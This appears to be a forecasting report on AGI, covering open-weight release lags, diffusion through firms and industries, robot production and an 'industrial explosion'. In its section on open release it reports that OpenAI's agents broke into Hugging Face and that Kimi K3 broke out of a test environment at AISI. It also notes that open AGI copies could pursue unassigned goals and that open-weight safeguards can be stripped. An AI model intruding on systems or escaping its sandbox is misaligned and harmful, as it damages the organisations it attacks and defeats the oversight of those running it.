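If anyone publishes an open AGI, its release date is the date a closed one goes on sale plus the open-weight lag. The table adds different lags to 14 January 2030, when general sale begins in the earlier example.

| Case | Lag | Open AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, by Epoch AI's main estimate | 4 months | May 2030 |
| Constant, by private benchmarks | 9 months | October 2030 |
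| Growing | 18 months | July 2031 |
| No release | None | Never |

In the growing-lag case, open models are 9 months behind closed ones at the start of 2027 and fall another 3 months behind each year. The lag on private benchmarks has grown about that fast since DeepSeek published R1. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was at its shortest then, so measuring from that point exaggerates the trend. Other evidence contradicts the trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, and Mozilla's analysis of METR's data found that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. A constant lag of six to ten months is the best guess while progress continues at its present pace. A growing lag becomes more likely if AI starts doing most of the research at a leading company.

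The possibility that nobody releases an AGI openly matters more than a few months of lag. Suppose a forecaster is certain about the date of sale and gives a 40% chance to a constant lag of 9 months, 30% to the growing lag and 30% to no release. Her probability of an open AGI is then 40% by October 2030 and 70% by July 2031, and it never rises further. If she thought release was less likely than not, she would have no median date.

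The AI Futures Project thinks it quite possible that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will exist inside a company at the end of 2027. If it does, and the same lags hold, with public sale after three and a half months and open weights nine months later, an open equivalent would arrive in January 2029. This is probably too early even if the forecast for TED-AI is right, because the leading company's research would by then be moving much faster than its followers', and governments would have had a year to react.

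### Running an open AGI

Few people could run an open AGI on a machine of their own. The memory that the weights take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up about 1.05 terabytes of memory, and the model needs more for the text it is processing. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding just the parameters would take 14 chips, which would cost about $420,000 at $30,000 each. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory they take up but could make the model less accurate.

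Most people would therefore rent an open AGI from one of the companies competing to host it, probably for little more than it costs to run. A bank or a hospital could buy its own servers to keep confidential data on site. Home use might come later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' benchmark results within a year. But a small model that does well on benchmarks may still lack the breadth an AGI needs.

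Customers could also change the model. A law firm could train it further on its own cases, and a government could adapt it to a minority language. The same access lets people remove safeguards, so CAISI warns that a model may be easier to misuse than its tests show, since they use ordinary prompts. A company hosting the model could still monitor its customers and turn away criminals, but people could avoid this by renting chips and installing the model themselves.

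The developer of an open AGI could not recall it, as with any open-weight model. This benefits honest users, because no company could withdraw or alter a model they rely on. When Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 in June, people using a downloaded model instead would have kept working.

### The argument over releasing one

Supporters of open release say it would stop a few companies or governments from controlling the most useful technology in the world. The owner of a service can raise prices, refuse a whole country or favour its own interests, and customers have no recourse. Open weights would solve only part of this problem, because the largest companies and states would still have the chips to run far more copies than anyone else. Competition between several closed services would also protect customers, if the companies didn't collude.

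A more practical argument for open release is that it helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't replace its systems that quickly. Defenders could also get the same help from a closed service, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, but they would depend on the provider for access.

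Researchers outside the companies also need weights. AISI uses open models for safety research that can't be done through a chat window, such as studying what happens inside a model as it works. Companies could give trusted researchers access to the weights without publishing them, but the companies would then choose who could examine their product.

The main argument against release is that it's permanent. A company that discovers after a month that its AGI can help an amateur make a biological weapon can restrict a service the same day, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Supporters reply that open models lag behind closed ones, so defenders have months to find and repair weaknesses using closed models before open models of the same level appear. This works fairly well for software, though the margin can be thin, since GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox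 from fixes that had not yet reached users. The lag helps much less with biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than four to ten months.

An open AGI might also pursue goals that nobody gave it, and no one could shut down every copy. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, according to Ding and Anderson, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. Closed development has not prevented this kind of failure either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. But OpenAI could stop its agents once it found them and hold back later models until it had better controls. With an open AGI, thousands of separate operators would each have to notice the problem and choose to act.

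The case for releasing an AGI openly is therefore much stronger some time after similar systems have gone on sale than when the first one appears. A developer that waited could learn from the closed systems' failures, and defenders could use those systems in the meantime. A fixed delay would not guarantee safety, because some dangers may never have a good defence. If developers or governments adopted a fixed delay, the date of an open AGI would depend partly on policy and not only on how fast followers catch up.

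## Spread through office work and other industries

A firm that buys or downloads an AGI still has to reorganize its work before its output rises much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect such changes to take decades even if AI improves very quickly. Others reply that an AGI would be more like a new employee than a new machine, so firms could put it to work almost at once. In 2026 many American firms used AI, but few had built it deeply into their work.

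### What a firm has to change

An insurer that buys an AGI to settle claims must give it access to customers' records, some of which may be on paper or in old software. The insurer must also rewrite procedures in which a clerk passes each file to a supervisor. Its lawyers must work out who pays if the AGI wrongly refuses a claim, and its regulator may want evidence that the decisions are fair. Managers will probably check the AGI's work until they trust it. Economists call spending on such changes complementary investment, because the technology is worth much less without it.

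The time saved also depends on which step is slow. If an insurance claim takes 20 working days, and 17 of them are spent waiting for repair quotes and medical reports, an AGI that instantly does the other three days' work shortens the claim by only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay, because earlier software had already achieved most of the possible gain in those steps. The insurer would still save on wages, so its costs could fall long before its customers noticed faster service.

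### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of production. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and only about half in 1919. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* estimates that the whole transformation took about fifty years from the motor's invention.

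In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The average also includes poor countries and years when the technology was still crude, so it probably overstates how long an American office would take to start using a finished AGI.

A successful change can look like a failure at first, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work. Its measured output falls by about 10%, because its accounts don't record the redesign as something of value. If 100 people can later do the work of 130, measured productivity jumps, but part of that jump is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. The three economists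 estimated that counting such investment related to computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

Flat productivity figures in 2026 therefore don't show whether AI will bring gains later, because productivity would be flat at first with either delayed benefits or none.

### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages. Invention produces a new AI method, innovation turns it into a product, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading large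 numbers of law firms to use the tool.

The two computer scientists call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet were, so they expect it to have large effects. They think each stage has its own speed limit. When mistakes are dangerous, people test a system slowly. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is information that comes too late to be useful.

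Firms also hold much of their knowledge in employees' heads, so an AI can't learn it from documents. Developers may have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. And people take time to change their habits. The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the hours in which people used it.

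Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because most of the limits lie outside the AI. They call decades their median outcome but give no probabilities. They concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### AGI as a new employee

Dwarkesh Patel thinks people blame slow adoption for what is really AI's lack of ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that a true AGI would be easier to bring into a firm than a person. It could read the firm's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. The firm could also test one copy and then hire a thousand identical ones, whereas every human hire is a risk. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy quickly and that an AGI could do whatever they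 do.

There is good reason not to treat the slow spread of today's AI as a forecast for AGI. Patel describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is an immune cell or only looks like one. A developer could train a model for that task, but not for the hundred other small judgments that differ between laboratories and from day to day. A person learns these from a few corrections, and Patel expects AI that can do the same within a decade or two of 2025. If an AI laboratory announced an AGI that passed some checklist but could not learn this way, firms would still have to prepare each job for it, and it would spread as slowly as today's AI.

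The comparison with immigrants weakens as the number of newcomers grows. A firm can absorb one excellent newcomer without changing anything else, but it can't hand over most of its work without wider changes. Many firms may also prefer not to dismiss people. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms responding to AI were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. If 15% of a firm's remaining human staff leave each year and the firm gives an AGI only the posts they vacate, the AGI will hold half of all posts after 4.3 years and 80% after ten.

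An AGI could do much of the reorganising itself. It could interview staff about what they know, write the new software and run the old and new procedures side by side. It would still need permission, and regulators, trade unions and managers who stand to lose their departments would all have a say. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could spread despite slow firms if bold start-ups or lightly regulated countries adopt it first and out-compete the rest. That seems likely in markets that anyone can enter, such as advertising or software, but it would help much less where newcomers need the same licence as everyone else.

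The two sides also disagree about how cautious people are now. Scott Alexander argues in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures often include mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Alexander is right that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion still sees the same patients at about the same speed. This kind of use therefore changes output much less than handing the work over to AI would.

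High prices could slow the spread of AGI even if firms were eager to adopt it. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, cites Patel's estimate that an H100 chip able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price at the time.

### How much firms used AI in 2026

Surveys of AI use give wildly different answers, mainly because they count different things.

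| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | July 2026 | 22% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Americans who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms whose executives report using any AI | Winter 2025–26 | 78% |
| Small firms from a Goldman Sachs training programme | August 2026 | 86% |
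| Working-age Americans who use generative AI at work every day | August 2025 | 12.6% |

The Census Bureau's survey of firms, which supplies the first two rows, is the best guide to the whole economy because it is nationally representative and repeats every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and 22% expected to within six months. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% from December to early May. By July the rate was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, so firms had predicted their AI use well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that they had also done so in 2025.

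Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a firm that uses AI only for its accounts. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, warns against reading the jump between the two questions as growth. Under the old question, adoption seemed to stall. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and that the share of adults using generative AI daily at work had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. The later rise suggests that adoption had paused rather than reached its limit. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that individuals' use of AI for work, the 41% in the table, grew fastest in the last quarter he examined.

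AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% of the small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% of those using AI had agents, and 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. These firms had all taken a business course, so they are probably keener than most. In another survey of small businesses, reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 6% of workers who used AI had it run tasks with little human involvement. Nearly half of the workers named privacy or security as an obstacle.

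Large firms have gone further with agents. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This could be the dip in the J-curve, or agents may not yet pay for themselves. The second explanation would become more likely if use rose for another year or two without a rise in profits.

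### Extending the curve

The spread of a technology often follows a logistic curve, which is slow at first, fastest at 50% and slow again near the end. On such a curve the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Here p is the share of firms using AI, t is time in months, a is the starting level and b is the speed. A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months gives b = 0.031, using natural logarithms. The curve then reaches 50% of firms in about December 2029 and 80% in about August 2033.

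A small error in the July 2026 figure would shift the projection by years. If the true figure was 21%, the curve reaches 80% at the end of 2035, and if it was 23%, in early 2032. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so workers would see it sooner than the average firm does. Weighted by employment, the starting figure is 32%, and at the same speed, firms with 80% of employees would use AI by about August 2031.

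The odds of a firm using AI are rising about two and a half times as fast as the odds of American factory power being electric rose between 1899 and 1919. But the factory figures measure the share of power that was electric, while the Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user even if just one employee asked a chatbot for help with a letter. The share of work done by AI would start much lower and could take much longer to rise.

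The projection describes firms adopting today's systems, so it isn't a forecast of AGI's spread either, and it would look the same if AGI never arrived. Scott Alexander gives an even chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. His estimate allows time for firms to redesign their work, so it is a better guide to deep use than the 2033 date.

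### Differences between industries

Knowledge-intensive industries use AI far more than others, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous site that summarises the Census Bureau's data, puts AI use at 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and 33.9% in finance and insurance. Current use is only a rough guide to how fast AGI would change an industry, because each industry has its own obstacles.

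Software development has the fewest barriers to AI adoption. The work is already digital, programs can test much of it, and nobody needs a licence to do it. Even so, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what is worth building, check the result and find users. An AGI could do the checking and perhaps decide what to build, but it can't give customers more time to use new programs.

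Finance also has digital records and strong competition, so trading firms could adopt an AGI very quickly. Regulators may then slow adoption. After automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Lending and insurance would probably take longer, because customers who are refused can demand a reason and sue.

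Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, separates legal work that involves processing information from work that requires judgment. An AGI could immediately search and summarise documents for a law firm. Written arguments are harder to hand over because reasonable people disagree about what makes a good one, and because a licensed lawyer has to answer for them in court. Competition could also offset the benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file three times as many pages, their clients may be no better off, and the judge has more to read.

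Medicine combines licensing, lawsuits, private records and formal approval of devices. Narayanan gives the example of radiologists, whose employment is projected to grow for decades, though he knows of no specific ability in which they still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Law and hospital practice may also protect the job, in which case a change in the rules could quickly reduce employment.

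Government may be the slowest to adopt AI, even though individual officials are willing to use it. In one survey that Alexander cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But agencies often need new laws or budgets to change how they work, and no competitor can replace an agency that falls behind. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

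### Forecasts of growth and employment

Business leaders expect small effects in the near term. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) reports that 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

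| Forecast for 2026 to 2028 | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Across the four countries, the executives' forecast amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs by the end of 2028. Because executives know their own plans, they can predict the next year or so better than outsiders can. But these executives used AI for an average of only about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all, so they may have little sense of what a much stronger system could do.

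Economists' forecasts for a decade also vary. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over a similar period. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable in 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%:

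productivity gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%

Acemoglu was considering the AI of 2024, but his formula also shows how much adoption would matter for AGI. Suppose an AGI could do 60% of tasks at a saving of 40%. If firms used it for 23% of those tasks after ten years, productivity would be 5.5% higher, or about 0.5% a year. If they used it for 80%, productivity would be 19% higher, or about 1.8% a year. The formula works best for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the gain much larger. Growth can be far faster in models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* because AI's output can be reinvested in more AI.

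LEAP's panellists expect AI to have a larger impact than the executives do, though over a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to electricity's, 24% that it will be comparable to agriculture's, and 11% that it will be greater still. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity within 14 years, far less time than electric motors took to transform factories.

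## Spread into robotics and physical work

An AGI could draft contracts on the day it went on sale, but it would need a robot to carry a box. Physical work requires a planner that decides what to do, a controller that turns each decision into movements, and a body that makes those movements. An AGI would supply the planner immediately. It could help researchers build better controllers, though these also depend on data from the physical world, and factories would have to build the bodies.

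### Planning and control

For a robot to make a bed, its planner has to recognise the pillows, detect that the duvet has slid to the floor and choose what to pick up first. General-purpose models are already fairly good at this. In *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), the robotics developer DeepCybo reports that its own model averaged 72.5 across 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

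A robot has to adjust its movements much faster than a large model can reason, for example when a glass starts to slip. *Helix* (2025) describes a control system from the humanoid robot maker Figure that divides the work between two models. A slower model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller, faster one uses its output to send commands to the joints 200 times a second. An AGI could replace the slower model, but the robot would still need something like the faster one.

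One robot would be enough to assemble the model car in Metaculus's harder AGI question, so passing that test would not show that robots were cheap or common.

### How images and instructions become movements

Most new controllers are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The company Physical Intelligence described one of the most capable in *π0.7* (2026). It works in a loop:

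1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current and recent images. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
2. A text prompt gives the task, such as peeling vegetables, and the current step, such as picking up the peeler. Either a person or another model chooses the steps.
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look after the step. It makes a new picture at least every four seconds.
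4. A language model processes all this, and a smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 movement commands.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model prepares new ones from fresh images. At 50 commands a second, each batch lasts 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

The language model has four billion parameters and the smaller network has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Both are far smaller than the model behind a leading chatbot, which helps them run quickly.

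Much of the training data for robots comes from people operating them remotely. Labeling data for speed, quality and mistakes let Physical Intelligence also use clumsy and failed attempts that a developer would otherwise throw away. When the robot works, the prompt specifies the highest quality and no mistakes. The model kept improving as the company added more data of lower average quality, but without the labels, extra data could make it worse.

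### Results in unfamiliar homes and on unfamiliar tasks

In September 2026 Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes around San Francisco that its robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. A version that had not first trained on videos of people succeeded in 8.3% of trials.

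Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure counted a trial as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or a person stepped in for safety. The robot had up to a minute for each of 13 to 15 toys and three minutes for each towel. Figure used the same training data for the three chores in both versions and scored the trials blind, so the comparison is good evidence that the videos helped.

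The result is weaker evidence that a robot could run a household, because Figure had trained the robot on the same three chores elsewhere, although the homes and objects were new. Figure also reported the results itself, and nobody has independently reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. If each chore had an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would finish all three only 18% of the time.

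Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The model followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors. It also succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a type of robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

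Robots still struggle with new tasks that have many steps. Physical Intelligence says that just telling π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work because the job has too many stages. But a person could talk the robot through it, and the company then used those spoken steps to train a planner that replaced the person. An AGI might give these instructions from the start, which would make existing controllers more useful immediately.

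*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports worse results for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. On tasks it had not trained for, apparently in simulation, the model succeeded 24% of the time on average. An average can also hide tasks that a robot cannot do at all. Even among familiar tasks, π0.5 took meat off a grill in every trial but never fitted a part onto a square peg.

Since October, other companies have been able to use Physical Intelligence's models as a service. Customers upload data from their own robots, adapt a model to their task and run it over the internet, according to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). So each customer still has work to do, even when a general robot model is released as a service. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reports that later in October the company was seeking a valuation of about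 $20 billion but had no revenue yet.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text and images that people had already put on the internet, but no comparable record exists of how to move a hand. Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Ambi Robotics, calls this the 100,000-year data gap in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. The number is how long a person would need to take in the words and images that train a large model, as he explains in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*.

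By comparison, *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, of real robot movements. The gap is still almost 9,000-fold, but nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. A robot model can start from a language model that already recognises a towel, so it only has to learn how to handle one.

Developers are trying to close the gap in four ways:

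- **Simulation.** Figure trained the part of its controller that keeps the robot balanced in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Even at normal speed, these would produce 100,000 years of practice in six months. Simulation suits walking better than handling cloth or food, because friction and soft materials are hard to model.
- **Video.** Figure pays for or collects recordings of people doing everyday tasks. Its collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 2,100 years of video a year. Reaching 100,000 years would take 48 years at that rate, or about five if the rate doubled every year.
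- **Remote operation.** This gives the most directly useful data, since it records the robot's own movements. At $20 an hour, 100,000 years of it would cost $17.5 billion in wages and occupy about 438,000 full-time operators for a year.
- **Robots at work.** If the 16,000 or so humanoids built in 2025 all worked eight hours a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data in 19 years. A million would need less than four months.

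Goldberg favours the last approach, in which engineers use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, then train better models on what the robots record. Ambi Robotics stands to gain if he is right. The difficulty is that a warehouse robot may repeat the same few movements for years, and a model learns much less from a thousand hours of handling similar parcels than from working in a thousand different homes.

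Judging by the remote-operation figure, cost alone would probably not prevent the gap from closing. The largest technology companies planned to spend more than 40 times that amount, about $725 billion, on data centres and other capital in 2026. Finding enough different places, objects and tasks to record would be harder.

### Touch and safety

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data to train humanoid robots. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. A video of someone doing up a button shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. According to Fortune's summary of his argument, a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and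 researchers have no tradition of recording touch as they have for speech and images.

Robot makers have two replies, and the first is to add touch. Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. The second is that many tasks need less touch than Brooks supposes. Physical Intelligence lists only images, text and joint positions as inputs for π0.7, yet the model can peel vegetables, make espresso and fold laundry with simple two-fingered grippers. These results count against the broadest version of his claim, but he could still be right about tasks such as finding a key in a full pocket, where a camera would show almost nothing.

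Brooks also advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, as Edwards (2025) reports in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*. A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance and can injure someone if it falls. Larger robots are much more dangerous because one twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much. Factories can put up barriers, as BMW did when it tried a Figure robot. In a home with small children, a robot on wheels would be safer, and most household jobs don't require legs. Brooks expects that in 15 years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, but that they won't look human.

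### Prices and current production

Robots would already be cheap enough for many jobs if they could do them. The company 1X is taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Fortune (2026) puts a factory humanoid at $35,000. If that robot worked 4,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost $1.75 an hour before electricity and repairs. If it worked at half a person's speed, it would cost $3.50 to do what a person does in an hour.

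Paying people to help a robot can cost more than the robot itself. If a supervisor earning $20 an hour watched four robots, each robot would cost another $5 an hour, and the work a person does in an hour would cost $13.50. Such help is normal today. NEO's owners can book a remote expert for difficult chores, and a customer that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders has a remote team that steps in when the models fail.

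In a BMW trial over ten months in 2025, a humanoid robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. The job was arranged around the robot and consisted of this one repetitive task.

The best overall production figures are estimates by Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
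|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable. Production of humanoids started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The figure for robot arms is easier to trust because the International Federation of Robotics separately counted just over 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025.

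### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

The time a robot population takes to grow depends on how often it doubles:

years = log₂(final number / starting number) / doublings per year

Growing from 100,000 humanoids to 100 million is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. Starting with a million robots would save only about three doublings.

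The last doublings are the hardest. Factories would have to make about 50 million humanoids in the final year of the slower path, and reach a rate of about 100 million a year on the faster one, which is roughly how many motor vehicles the world makes annually.

Denain and Rivière found that the scarcest parts for building humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, and the world's current output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

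Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Agility Robotics makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year at its factory in the United States and aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière think the factory might reach 60% of that target. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and making 50 million would take about 100.

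Their main scenario assumes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when world production is about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The first range requires roughly 1 to 1.3 doublings a year and the second 1.5 to 1.9, so the ten-year and five-year paths in the example are reasonable outer limits. The scenario leaves out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up the later years.

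### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that after AGI, physical production could grow faster and faster in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so production does not have to wait for robots. A person with a camera and an earpiece could repair a transformer while an AGI told her which part to check next. Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Over five years, that would mean growth of 58% a year. Even if laid-off office workers tripled the physical workforce, each worker would have to produce more than three times as much. Instructions can prevent mistakes and idle time, but such a large gain would also require many more machines and materials.

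Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories, with the physical technology of today, could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar rate from data on American industry. The reasoning can be put in a simple formula:

doubling time in years = 0.69 / (r × s)

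Here r is the value of new machines that each dollar's worth of existing machines can make in a year, after replacing worn-out ones, and s is the share of this output that goes into expansion. With r = 0.7 and everything reinvested, industry doubles every year. In today's economy, industry growing this fast would soon run out of workers, but if robots do all the work, the new machines include new workers.

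The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products almost atom by atom. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling every week at that point. Twenty weeks of this would multiply industry about a millionfold, so limited natural resources would soon stop the growth. Nobody has built such machines, which makes this stage far more speculative than the others.

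There are serious objections to the second stage:

- **Materials.** A robot factory can't copy itself unless mines, smelters and chip plants grow as well, and the slowest of these sets the pace. Robots could work in the mines too, but they would have to find and open new deposits.
- **Energy.** The robots themselves need little. If 100 million of them drew 500 watts each, they would use under 2% of the world's electricity. Making steel, chips and more robots would take much more, and power supply would have to expand almost as fast as industry.
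- **Permits.** Two years spent on each new factory rules out yearly doubling unless companies start the next factories before the last ones open. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage here.
- **Demand.** People want homes and holidays as well as more factories. If they consumed half of the output, s would fall to 0.5 and the doubling time would rise to two years.

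Wartime production shows that a single industry can more than double its output each year. American tank output rose about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War. But the government took workers, steel and factories from other industries, and an entire economy has no other industries to take from. The government also guaranteed demand, and production collapsed when the war ended. It is therefore plausible that robot production could double every year for several years, but much less plausible that industry as a whole could.

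### Driverless taxis

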